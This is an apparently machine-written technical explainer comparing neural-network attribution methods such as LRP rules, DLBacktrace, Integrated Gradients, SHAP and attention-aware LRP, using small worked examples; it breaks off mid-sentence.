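# Layer-by-layer attribution of neural network predictions without perturbed inputs or baselines

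## What it means to explain a prediction layer by layer

Layer-by-layer attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network, such as a credit score or the score for the label "dog". They divide that number backward through the network until every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) has a share of it. The best-known method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015. AryaXAI, now Lexsi Labs, released a newer one, DLBacktrace, in 2024. Both use the network's own weights and internal values, while many other methods also need either a large number of altered copies of the input or a second input for comparison.

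### A network small enough to follow by hand

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on two features, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Between these inputs and the final score sits one layer of two units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2024), in *DLBacktrace*, write the work of a whole layer as y = Φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the weights, b the biases, Φ the activation function and y the list of activations. The lender's network is:

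- surplus unit = ReLU(2 × income − debt)
- heavy-debt unit = ReLU(debt − 5)
- output score = 3 × surplus unit − 4 × heavy-debt unit

The bias of −5 keeps the heavy-debt unit at zero until debt passes $50,000. For an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, the surplus unit is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, the heavy-debt unit is zero, and the output score is 12. This calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. Large networks do the same kind of arithmetic with millions or billions of weights, and nobody can see the reasons for a score by reading those weights.

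An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature, or each unit inside the network, contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They also show that an attribution can reveal problems that a model's accuracy does not. One of their text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, but an attribution for one post gave much of the credit to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

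### Explaining with altered inputs

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method Ribeiro and colleagues used, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input and switches off a random selection of features in each, deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs every copy through the model and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the results, and its coefficients are the attribution. With 5,000 copies, an explanation of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. For an image network it took about ten minutes.

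Because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run on the same input can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more copies reduces the variation but requires more runs of the model.

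Kernel SHAP, the other widely used perturbation-based method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Here the players are features, and an absent feature takes a value from some reference. For example, suppose the reference is an average applicant who earns $20,000, owes $30,000 and has a score of 3. Replacing only the income with the real applicant's raises the score to 9, replacing only the debt raises it to 6, and replacing both raises it to 12. Income therefore adds 6 and debt adds 3 in either order, and together they account for the 9-point difference between the two applicants' scores.

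The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so twenty features give more than a million. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that Kernel SHAP avoids evaluating them all by fitting a weighted linear formula to a sample of them. The formula's coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly if it used every combination, but with only a sample, they again vary depending on which combinations are drawn. The combinations may also describe people who could not exist, a problem that more samples cannot fix. Sarpong and Commey note that age, tenure and account balance tend to move together in credit data. Mixing one person's age with another's tenure can yield a customer of 22 who has held an account for thirty years. The training data contained nobody like this, so the model's output for such a customer is extrapolation. The model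 may also be extrapolating when part of a photograph is greyed out.

### Explaining against a baseline

Integrated Gradients avoids random copies by using gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

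Their remedy is to choose a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, and to follow the straight line from it to the real input:

share of feature i = (input value − baseline value) × average gradient for feature i along the line

The shares add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say that computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For text, they suggest a baseline in which the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word, is all zeros.

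In the loan example, a baseline of no income and no debt gives income +18 and debt −6. Using the average applicant as the baseline gives income +6 and debt +3, the same split that the Shapley calculation produced. Debt changes sign because owing $20,000 lowers the score compared with owing nothing but raises it compared with owing $30,000. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier experiments on real models also found that a baseline of zeros and a baseline of average values could give opposite signs for most features. No single baseline stands out as the right one. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports tests of a variant of the method with twelve baselines, including plain colours, random noise, and blurred and scrambled images. Their effects differed from one image network to another and followed no general pattern.

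Researchers disagree about whether dependence on a baseline is a defect. Sankarapu and colleagues object that users must construct a baseline for each dataset and change it as the data shift, which they call extremely difficult when there are many features. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the baseline as part of the question, since blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. The loan example supports this view, because "How much did debt matter?" has no single answer until somebody says what the debt is to be compared with. The practical objection still holds, however, because a user with a thousand columns of data may have no good idea what a neutral row would look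 like.

### Dividing the score backward

Backward methods run an ordinary forward pass and keep all the activations. They then split the output score among the units that fed it, split each unit's portion among the units below it, and continue down to the input. The portion that a unit or feature receives is its relevance.

For the applicant with a score of 12, the surplus unit contributed 3 × 4 = 12 and the heavy-debt unit contributed nothing, so the surplus unit receives all the relevance. Its activation of 4 was the sum of +6 from income and −2 from debt. Dividing the 12 in those proportions gives income 12 × 6/4 = 18 and debt 12 × (−2)/4 = −6. The formula for the split is called a propagation rule. The simplest rule splits relevance in proportion to the contributions, and other rules give different shares.

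The relevance adds up to 12 in every layer, with 12 at the output, 12 + 0 in the middle layer and 18 − 6 at the input. This property, called conservation, means that the relevance a layer passes down adds up to the relevance it received. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, written by the developers of LRP, describes conservation as the method's underlying principle.

A backward pass saves a lot of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) points out that methods with a backward pass can score all of them in one or a few passes, whereas perturbation-based methods call the model repeatedly. Backward methods also use no random sampling, so repeating a run on the same input returns the same scores. However, they need access to the model's weights, so unlike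 LIME and Kernel SHAP, they cannot explain a model that runs on someone else's server and returns only its outputs.

### Two meanings of "layer-wise"

"Layer-wise" usually means that the method scores the units inside each layer as it works back from the output to the inputs. Explaining a prediction this way therefore gives the relevance of the internal units as well as that of the inputs. The documentation of LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), an LRP program for transformers (the type of network behind chatbots), describes these values for every neuron as a by-product. A bank could use them to find which internal unit accounted for most of a rejected applicant's score.

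The other meaning is a ranking of whole layers, for example that layer 7 mattered more than layer 3. Some descriptions of DLBacktrace suggest this meaning. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) write in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* that it traces "the influence of each layer on the final prediction", and Sankarapu and colleagues list analyzing the relevance attributed to each layer as one of its uses.

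When relevance is conserved, layers cannot be ranked by their total relevance, because every layer's total equals the same output score. In DLBacktrace the totals can differ, but Sankarapu and colleagues attribute any relevance lost on the way down to the biases, so a smaller total measures how much the biases absorbed. Other figures do vary between layers, such as the amounts of positive and negative relevance, which are +18 and −6 at the input of the lender's network and +12 and 0 in the middle. These amounts show how much cancelling occurs at each layer. To learn how much the score depends on a layer, one would have to run a different experiment, changing or removing that layer and observing the output.

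### The claims made for backward methods

Sengupta and colleagues write that DLBacktrace avoids altered inputs and baselines, "making it more resistant to manipulation and more stable across architectures". Two of the three also wrote the DLBacktrace paper, which promises in addition explanations that accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. Between them the two papers make four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

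- **No baseline.** The attribution does not depend on a reference input.
- **Faithfulness.** The attribution matches what the model used.
- **Stability.** Small changes to the input do not produce large changes in the attribution.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** Nobody can easily alter the attribution on purpose while the prediction stays nearly the same.

A backward method may still depend on a baseline, even though the user never supplies one. The backward split of the loan score, +18 and −6, is exactly what Integrated Gradients gave with a baseline of zeros, and Sundararajan and colleagues class LRP among the methods that employ a baseline. Working from the real weights does not guarantee faithfulness either, because the method's designers choose how to split the score, and two propagation rules can produce different attributions from the same weights and activations.

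An attribution computed without perturbing the input can still change sharply when the input changes, although the wording of Sengupta and colleagues makes stability a consequence of avoiding altered inputs. Suppose an applicant to the same lender earns $30,000 and owes $50,000. The score is 3, and the proportional split gives income +18 and debt −15. If the debt rises by $100, the score falls only to 2.93, but debt's share falls to about −35. The heavy-debt unit has just risen above zero, and its activation of 0.01 is the sum of 5.01 from debt and −5 from the bias. Because these two contributions nearly cancel, splitting in proportion to them assigns about −20 to debt and +20 to the bias. The method uses no random copies and would return the same figures on every run, yet adding $100 to the debt more than doubled the weight it placed on debt. Other propagation rules may dampen such jumps,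 but this needs to be measured for each rule.

The argument that backward methods resist manipulation is sounder, but narrow. Sengupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a harmless one. Sarpong and Commey explain that this deception works because LIME and Kernel SHAP feed the model unrealistic inputs, on which a dishonest designer can train it to behave differently. A backward method does not use such inputs, so the deception fails. However, Sarpong and Commey also describe attacks on gradient-based attributions that do not need those inputs. These attacks add a barely visible change to an image, which leaves the prediction almost untouched but changes the attribution substantially.

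## How relevance is divided in ordinary layers

LRP began as a set of constraints on propagation rules. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) require total relevance to be conserved between layers and define a unit's relevance as the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above.

Many ways of dividing the score meet these constraints, and some are useless. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that splits relevance by the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. Total relevance is the same in every layer, but every pixel gets the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against a prediction. Conservation is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is right.

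### The basic rule

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is enough to compare the rules:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(0.5 × x1 + x2)
- output = 2 × h1 + h2

For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the hidden activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 4.

An input's contribution to a unit is its value times the connecting weight. The basic rule, which some papers call LRP-0 or the z-rule, is the proportional split from the loan example:

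relevance sent to input i = unit's relevance × contribution of i ÷ sum of contributions

The output unit has a relevance of 4. The hidden units h1 and h2 each contribute 2 to the output, so each receives a relevance of 2. The activation of h1 is the sum of +2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so h1 passes 2 × 2/1 = 4 to x1 and 2 × (−1)/1 = −2 to x2. The two inputs contribute equally to h2, so each receives 1 from it. The total attribution is 5 for x1 and −1 for x2, which sum to 4. The minus sign is correct for this input, because setting x2 to zero raises the output from 4 to 5.

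The same formula works for convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image networks. Such a layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. A unit whose input is a three-by-three patch divides its relevance among those nine pixels, and a pixel in several overlapping patches receives the sum of its shares. The formula also works for pooling layers, which shrink the image. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a patch. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) treats it as a convolution with a weight of 1 on the largest value and 0 elsewhere, so the largest value gets all the relevance.

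Bach and colleagues tried the basic rule on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. They started from the scores before the final softmax step, which turns them into probabilities. When they explained the score for "6" on an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit got strongly positive relevance. The arc at the top, which a 6 does not have, got enough negative relevance to make the whole score negative. A method that showed only which parts of the image mattered would not have distinguished the two.

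### Where relevance leaks

Most real units have a bias, which is part of the unit's sum but belongs to no input. Suppose h2 had a bias of 2. Its activation would be 4 and the output 6. Bach and colleagues count the bias in the denominator, so the inputs of a unit receive only this fraction of its relevance:

1 − bias ÷ (sum of contributions + bias)

Here the fraction is 1 − 2/4, or one half. The attribution is still (5, −1), which totals 4, and the bias has absorbed the other 2. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the missing part over the inputs if a user needs the full total.

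A negative bias instead adds relevance, as it did for the loan applicant with $50,100 of debt. The heavy-debt unit passed on 1 + 5/0.01 = 501 times its own relevance of −0.04, which produced debt's extra −20.

Other papers leave the bias out of the denominator. Sarpong and Commey define the basic rule this way. Under their definition, LRP conserves relevance by construction, and the inputs also get the bias's share. With the bias of 2 on h2, the attribution changes from (5, −1) to (6, 0). In the loan example, debt would get only −0.04 from the heavy-debt unit, and the jump would disappear.

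However, leaving out the bias creates a different problem, because contributions that nearly cancel can then receive very large relevances. Suppose a unit has contributions of 3 and −2.99, a bias of 5 and a relevance of 5.01. If the denominator includes the bias, the two inputs get 3 and −2.99. If it does not, the denominator is 0.01 and they get about 1,503 and −1,498. Relevance is still conserved, since the unrounded values add up to 5.01, but neither number means much. An LRP result can thus depend on whether the software includes the bias in the denominator, a detail that users seldom see.

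### The epsilon rule

Bach and colleagues noted that relevance can grow without limit when a unit's sum is close to zero. Their first remedy was a stabiliser, a small positive number ε that pushes the denominator away from zero:

relevance sent to input i = unit's relevance × contribution of i ÷ (sum + ε)

For a unit with a negative sum, the formula subtracts ε instead. The stabiliser absorbs some relevance, which is a second source of loss. Without biases, a unit with a positive sum passes on the fraction sum ÷ (sum + ε). If ε is 1, h1 (sum 1) passes on half its relevance and h2 (sum 2) passes on two thirds. The rule therefore weakens the paths through units whose inputs are small or nearly cancel, which makes it useful for filtering noise.

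The attribution depends strongly on the size of ε. With ε = 0.01, the attribution in the small network is (4.94, −0.98), close to the basic result. With ε = 1, it is (2.13, −0.27), and more than half of the output score is lost. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses 10⁻¹⁶, which only prevents division by zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1 in the last layer of a tissue-image classifier. The formula printed in the graph paper also keeps only positive contributions, so two papers that report an "epsilon rule" may have computed quite different things.

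### Rules that favour positive contributions

In h1, the basic rule split a relevance of 2 into shares of +4 and −2. Image networks have units with hundreds of inputs that partly cancel, and over many layers the opposing shares can grow into a speckle of pixels with strong positive and negative relevance. Several rules reduce this cancellation by giving more weight to positive contributions.

The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, leaves the negative weights unchanged, and then divides relevance as the basic rule does. With γ = 1, the contributions to h1 become 4 and −1 instead of 2 and −1, so x1 gets 2.67 from h1 and x2 gets −0.67. The shares from h2 stay at 1 each, because both of its weights double. The attribution is now (3.67, 0.33).

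The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, so all of h1's relevance goes to x1 and the result is (3, 1). *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) shows that this rule is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows. The rule suits layers whose inputs are never negative, such as those that follow a ReLU.

The basic, gamma and z-plus results each add up to 4, but they differ on whether x2 counted for or against the score. Under the gamma rule, the sign of x2's relevance depends on γ. The relevance is −0.33 at γ = 0.25, the value Nyiri and Gibaru use in their tests, zero at γ = 0.5, and positive above that.

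The positive relevance of x2 reflects its effect when x1 is zero, where raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 through h2. With x1 at 2, the same change lowers the output from 5 to 4, because x2 also reduces h1, which counts double. The z-plus rule includes x2's positive contribution to h2 but ignores its negative contribution to h1, so a user who reads the resulting 1 as "x2 raised this score" would be wrong about this prediction.

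Sarpong and Commey add that under certain rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. If the output in the example were h1 + h2 instead, x2 would cancel out as long as both units are active, leaving 1.5 × x1. The basic rule correctly gives x2 a relevance of zero, but the z-plus rule gives it 1 out of a total of 3.

The alpha-beta rule keeps negative contributions but handles them separately:

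relevance sent to input i = unit's relevance × (α × share of positive contributions − β × share of negative contributions)

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues write the second term with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so the popular setting appears as α = 2, β = 1 in some papers and as α = 2, β = −1 in others. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule in either version. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the α = 2 setting produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but their appearance is not evidence about the model.

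This rule conserves relevance only at units with both positive and negative contributions, although Bach and colleagues offered it as a stabiliser that does not leak relevance and the later papers describe it as conserving. In the small network, the output unit and h2 have no negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the formula therefore doubles their relevance and subtracts nothing, giving an attribution of (12, 0), three times the output score. A program can avoid this by setting α to 1 for such units, which here gives (5, −1).

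The problem is probably common in tabular data. A column such as "region" usually enters a network in one-hot form, as one column per region, with a 1 for the applicant's region and 0 in the others. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* reports that the alpha-beta rule was "quite unstable" whenever β differed from zero and the inputs or weights contained many zeros, and names one-hot columns as a frequent cause.

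### Rules for the first layer

Pixels need separate treatment because they can be negative after the usual rescaling, and because a pixel with the value zero receives no relevance under any of the rules above, whatever its weight. If black is coded as zero, black pixels never receive relevance, even though, as Bach and colleagues point out, the absence of a stroke can also be evidence. For example, the missing horizontal bar helps distinguish a 1 from a 7.

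*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a software package for LRP and related methods, notes that some rules exist only for the input layer. The simplest is the w² rule, which divides relevance by the squares of the weights and takes no account of the pixel values. The rule for bounded pixels, often written zᴮ, uses the fact that a pixel has a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h. It measures each pixel against whichever limit would have lowered the unit's activation the most:

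- for a positive weight, (pixel value − l) × weight
- for a negative weight, (pixel value − h) × weight

Both quantities are zero or more, and the rule divides relevance in proportion to them. Suppose x1 and x2 are pixels that range from 0 to 3. For h1, x1 scores (2 − 0) × 1 = 2 and x2 scores (1 − 3) × (−1) = 2. The score for x2 is positive because a brighter x2 would have lowered h1 further. The attribution is (2, 2). With a range from 0 to 5, it would be (1.67, 2.33), making x2 the more important pixel.

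This dependence on the range matters for the claim that LRP needs no reference input. Bach and colleagues also considered Taylor decomposition, which explains a score by its slope at a second, similar input where the score is zero. They found such inputs hard to choose and noted that LRP, unlike Taylor decomposition, does not need one. The limits l and h bring a kind of reference back into the first layer, although the image format sets them and the user does not have to pick them.

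The table gives the attribution of the same prediction under each rule. The last two rules apply only to the first layer, and the layers above it use the basic rule.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.13 | −0.27 | 1.87 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.33 | −0.33 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Z-plus | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
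| w² | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Bounded pixels, 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

### Why practitioners mix the rules

Each unit's relevance depends only on what is passed down from the layer above, so each layer can have its own rule. The innsight paper calls such a combination a composite rule. For images, according to Nyiri and Gibaru, the gamma rule is usually used in the lower layers, near the pixels, and the epsilon or gamma rule in the higher ones. The tissue-image network follows a similar pattern, with the epsilon rule in its fully connected last layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

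Sarpong and Commey instead place the gamma rule in the upper layers, but the reasons for mixing rules favour using it in the lower ones. Nyiri and Gibaru explain that relevance in the lower layers has to be smooth because those layers are close to the map that people will see. In the upper layers, negative contributions often separate one class from another, as in the digit example, and a rule that suppresses them would blur that difference.

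Using the same rule in every layer can produce very poor attributions. Nyiri and Gibaru applied the epsilon rule to all layers of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, then kept the 25% of pixels with the most relevance and blacked out the rest. The network recognised about 2.5% of the resulting images, compared with roughly 90% of the complete ones. On ResNet50, a deeper network, the relevance values became too large for the computer to represent until Nyiri and Gibaru raised ε above 1, and the attributions were then poor.

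Sarpong and Commey report that composite rules match a model's behaviour better than any single rule. Still, part of the case for composite rules is that their heatmaps look smoother, and a heatmap can look smoother because the rules discarded evidence that the model used. The analyst also has many rules and settings to choose from, and few users check how these choices affect a heatmap before interpreting it. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) applies four rules to one fixed model and the same test data, so any difference between the attributions must come from the rules.

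### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru wanted a method with no small denominators and no settings. They had tried the basic rule, without biases in the denominator, on digits against an uneven grey background, and many of the top-ranked pixels had little to do with the digit. Their Relative LRP removes the division by the unit's sum:

relevance sent to input i = contribution of i × unit's relevance ÷ number of inputs to the unit

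In the small network, each hidden unit gets 2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 4. Then x1 gets (2 × 4 + 1 × 4) ÷ 2 = 6, and x2 gets (−1 × 4 + 1 × 4) ÷ 2 = 0. No denominator can come close to zero.

However, the method no longer conserves relevance in a useful sense. Nyiri and Gibaru state that the attribution adds up to the output "up to a factor". Here the factor is 1.5, but any nonzero total equals the output times some factor, so the statement is informative only if the factor is constant. In fact, it changes with the input. Doubling both inputs doubles the output to 8 but raises the attribution to (48, 0), which makes the factor 6. Because the factor varies, the scores cannot be compared between images, though they can still rank pixels within one image.

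The ranking changes too. Both hidden units had a relevance of 4, but h1 passed on a total of 2 and h2 passed on 4, because h2's activation is twice as large. The basic rule divides by the sum, so a unit's activation isn't counted a second time. Relative LRP counts it again in every layer, so strongly active units dominate. That may be why its maps concentrate more on objects.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested their method, Relative LRP, on a network they had trained to tell cats from dogs with 98% accuracy. They kept only the most relevant inputs of each test image and set the others to zero. With 15% of the inputs, the network was right 81% of the time with Relative LRP and 62% with the best of the other rules, while guessing would give about 50%. Relative LRP also beat the other rules on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50, in tests on two images from each of 1,000 categories. However, they compared it only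 with single rules applied to the whole network, although they write that practitioners usually combine rules to get the best results. To merge the two paths created by ResNet50's skip connections, they also had to rescale each path by a ratio of totals, which brings back a division that can go wrong.

Their tests did indicate that the networks depended on inputs with negative relevance, which counts against rules such as z-plus that cannot show them. On the digits, accuracy fell as they added back pixels between roughly the top 20% and the top 80%, ranked by relevance. On the cats and dogs, it rose sharply after 80%, when the inputs with the most negative relevance returned. When they ranked the digit pixels by absolute relevance instead, the top 5% were enough for more than 98% accuracy.

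### Reading off the effective linear map

A second approach avoids propagation rules. For any one input, a ReLU acts as a switch that multiplies by 1 or 0. Once these switches are fixed, the network is just a chain of weighted sums, and the chain reduces to a single one. In the small network both units are active, so

output = 2 × (x1 − x2) + (0.5 × x1 + x2) = 2.5 × x1 − x2

Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives (5, −1), the same as the basic rule. The two match because both equal gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases. The basic rule therefore describes the formula that the network applied to this input, not the formula that would have applied if a switch had changed.

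Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, call the list of coefficients, here (2.5, −1), a pullback. They extend the idea to smooth activation functions, where the pullback and the gradient differ. For example, SiLU multiplies its input z by a gate σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that increases with z. At z = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.73. The pullback treats the gate as fixed and uses 0.73 as the coefficient, so coefficient × input equals the output. The gradient is 0.93 because it includes the effect of z on the gate, so gradient × input overshoots the output. Satkiewicz and colleagues apply the same principle to attention in transformers.

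Their main proposal, Semantic Pullbacks, gives up some of this exactness. They argue that a hard switch makes explanations erratic, since a tiny change in the input can turn a unit on or off and change the attribution substantially. They therefore replace the ReLU's 0 or 1 with a gradual value, Φ(z/τ), during the backward pass only, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Here z is the unit's sum before the ReLU, Φ is the cumulative bell curve and τ sets the amount of softening. Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the unit would be active for a similar input, if z varies around its current value in a bell curve of width τ.

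With τ = 1, the switches for h1 and h2 become 0.84 and 0.98. The coefficients multiplied by the inputs are (4.34, −0.71), which add up to 3.64 instead of 4. In the loan example, softening the switches makes the attribution steadier. The extra $100 of debt that made the basic rule's attribution jump by about 20 now changes debt's relevance through the heavy-debt unit only from −10 to −10.1. But at $50,000 that unit was off, so the softened rule assigns debt negative relevance through a unit that had no influence on the score. This is wrong as an account of one calculation, but reasonable as an account of how the network treats similar applicants.

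Satkiewicz and colleagues tested softened pullbacks on 1,000 photographs with ResNet50 and found them far more stable than gradient × input. Max-Sensitivity, the largest change found in an attribution under slight random changes to the input, was 0.16 for softened pullbacks and 1.14 for gradient × input. They also report a lower, and therefore better, Infidelity of about 65, compared with 423. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from an attribution for an altered image and the actual change.

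The evidence on faithfulness is weaker than it looks from these figures. Infidelity depends on the scale of the attribution, and by definition an attribution of all zeros would score only the average squared change in output. Without that number for comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from smaller values. The correlation between relevance and the effect of altering pixels does not depend on scale. It reached only 0.10 for the softened pullbacks, against about zero for gradient × input. The comparison did not include LRP with any rule. The implementation also leaves out biases, so it loses relevance as the basic rule does. With a bias of 2 on h2, the map still accounts for only 4 of the 6.

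*Linear Lens* (Danish, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) also uses the linear part of each layer, but to label units instead of explaining single predictions. For each unit in the first layer, the method multiplies inputs by weights, drops the signs and averages over many samples. The result is each feature's percentage share of the influence on the unit. A unit dominated by one feature, such as temperature in a model that forecasts electricity use, is "monosemantic". A unit with several important features is "polysemantic", and one whose influences are spread almost evenly is "dead", even if it is active. In deeper layers, the method repeats the calculation with the previous layer's activations as inputs and traces the labels back to the original features.

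Without the signs, Linear Lens cannot show that x2 lowered h1 or produce anything comparable to (5, −1). Danish and colleagues' central result is that between 86% and 98% of first-layer units were polysemantic in models of homes, shops and factories. They sort units by how evenly the influences are spread, and count a unit as polysemantic if it lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its layer's average. In any bell curve, 90% of cases fall within that range, so the cutoff alone would produce a figure of about 90% whatever the networks had learned.

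## How relevance passes through transformers and arbitrary networks

The LRP rules for ordinary layers divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum whose weights are the same for every input. Transformers also multiply some activations by others and rescale all the features of a word or image patch together. These operations don't have fixed weights, so LRP needs extra rules for them. The two main proposals differ on whether a word should get credit for directing the network's attention to another word.

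### Why attention breaks the ordinary rules

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or square patches of an image) and represents each token by a list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token, which gives one attention score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

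attention weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The output is the average of the values under these weights. A unit that does all this is an attention head, and each layer of a large model has many of them. Real queries, keys and values are lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to compare the rules. Suppose a head updates the word "film" in the phrase "great film":

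- query of "film" = 1.1
- keys = 1 for "great" and 0 for "film"
- values = 4 for "great" and 0 for "film"
- attention scores = 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 and 1.1 × 0 = 0
- attention weights = 0.75 and 0.25
- output = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3

The value of "film" adds nothing to the output, but its query affects the attention weights. If the query were zero, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 2.

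Applying the basic rule requires knowing which numbers are weights and which are inputs, but here both factors of 0.75 × 4 depend on the input. Treating the attention weight as fixed gives the whole 3 to the value, and treating the value as fixed gives the whole 3 to the attention weight. Doing both distributes 6 instead of 3. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove that the epsilon rule breaks conservation in this way when it passes relevance to both factors.

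Gradient × input also assigns too much relevance. In the example, it gives 3 to the value of "great", 0.82 to its key and 0.82 to the query of "film", a total of 4.65. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, the excess is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values, multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. The excess is therefore large when a head attends strongly to tokens with large values, and some heads get too much weight in the explanation while others get too little.

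### Why normalisation breaks them too

Layer normalisation keeps activations in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a token's features from each feature and divides by their standard deviation:

output i = (input i − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Every output depends on every feature of the token, because all of them affect the mean and the variance.

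Doubling all the features leaves the outputs almost unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. Gradient × input therefore assigns the features almost no relevance in total. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that passes through is ε ÷ (variance + ε), which is about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth.

These errors are visible in whole networks. Ali and colleagues compared the output score with the total attribution on many inputs. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the gradient × input totals were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

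### Conservative propagation: hold the attention fixed

Ali and colleagues propose to freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at the values they had in the forward pass. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Once the attention weights are constants, the head is an ordinary weighted sum of values and the basic rule applies:

relevance sent to value i = output's relevance × (attention weight i × value i) ÷ output

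In layer normalisation, the frozen denominator cancels, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. Suppose a token has two features, 3 and 1. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the outputs are 1 and −1. The first output equals half of 3 minus half of 1, or 1.5 − 0.5. If that output has a relevance of 1, the features get relevances of 1.5 and −0.5.

CP-LRP needs no special backward code, since a programmer can mark the frozen quantities as constants and run gradient × input on the result. On movie reviews this took 12 milliseconds, against 17 for unmodified gradient × input, because the program had fewer gradients to compute. The relevance totals followed the output scores closely, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small gaps to bias terms.

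In the "great film" example, CP-LRP assigns 3 to "great" and 0 to "film". Relevance is conserved, but the query and the keys receive none, even though the query of "film" raised the output from 2 to 3. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) says that this kind of method explains the network conditioned on the attention pattern it produced. The method can show what a head took from each token but not why the head attended to that token.

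### AttnLRP: follow the attention back to its causes

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the model's computation and cannot score anything inside the query and key layers. Their method, AttnLRP, divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product:

relevance sent to value i = ½ × output's relevance × (attention weight i × value i) ÷ output

Attention weight i and the factor it multiplies receive equal shares of the relevance. One justification for this equal split is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so when the factors are changed from zero to their actual values one at a time, the second change adds the whole product. Averaging over both orders gives each factor half. This derivation uses a baseline even though the user doesn't supply one.

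For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues approximate the function by its slope at the actual scores:

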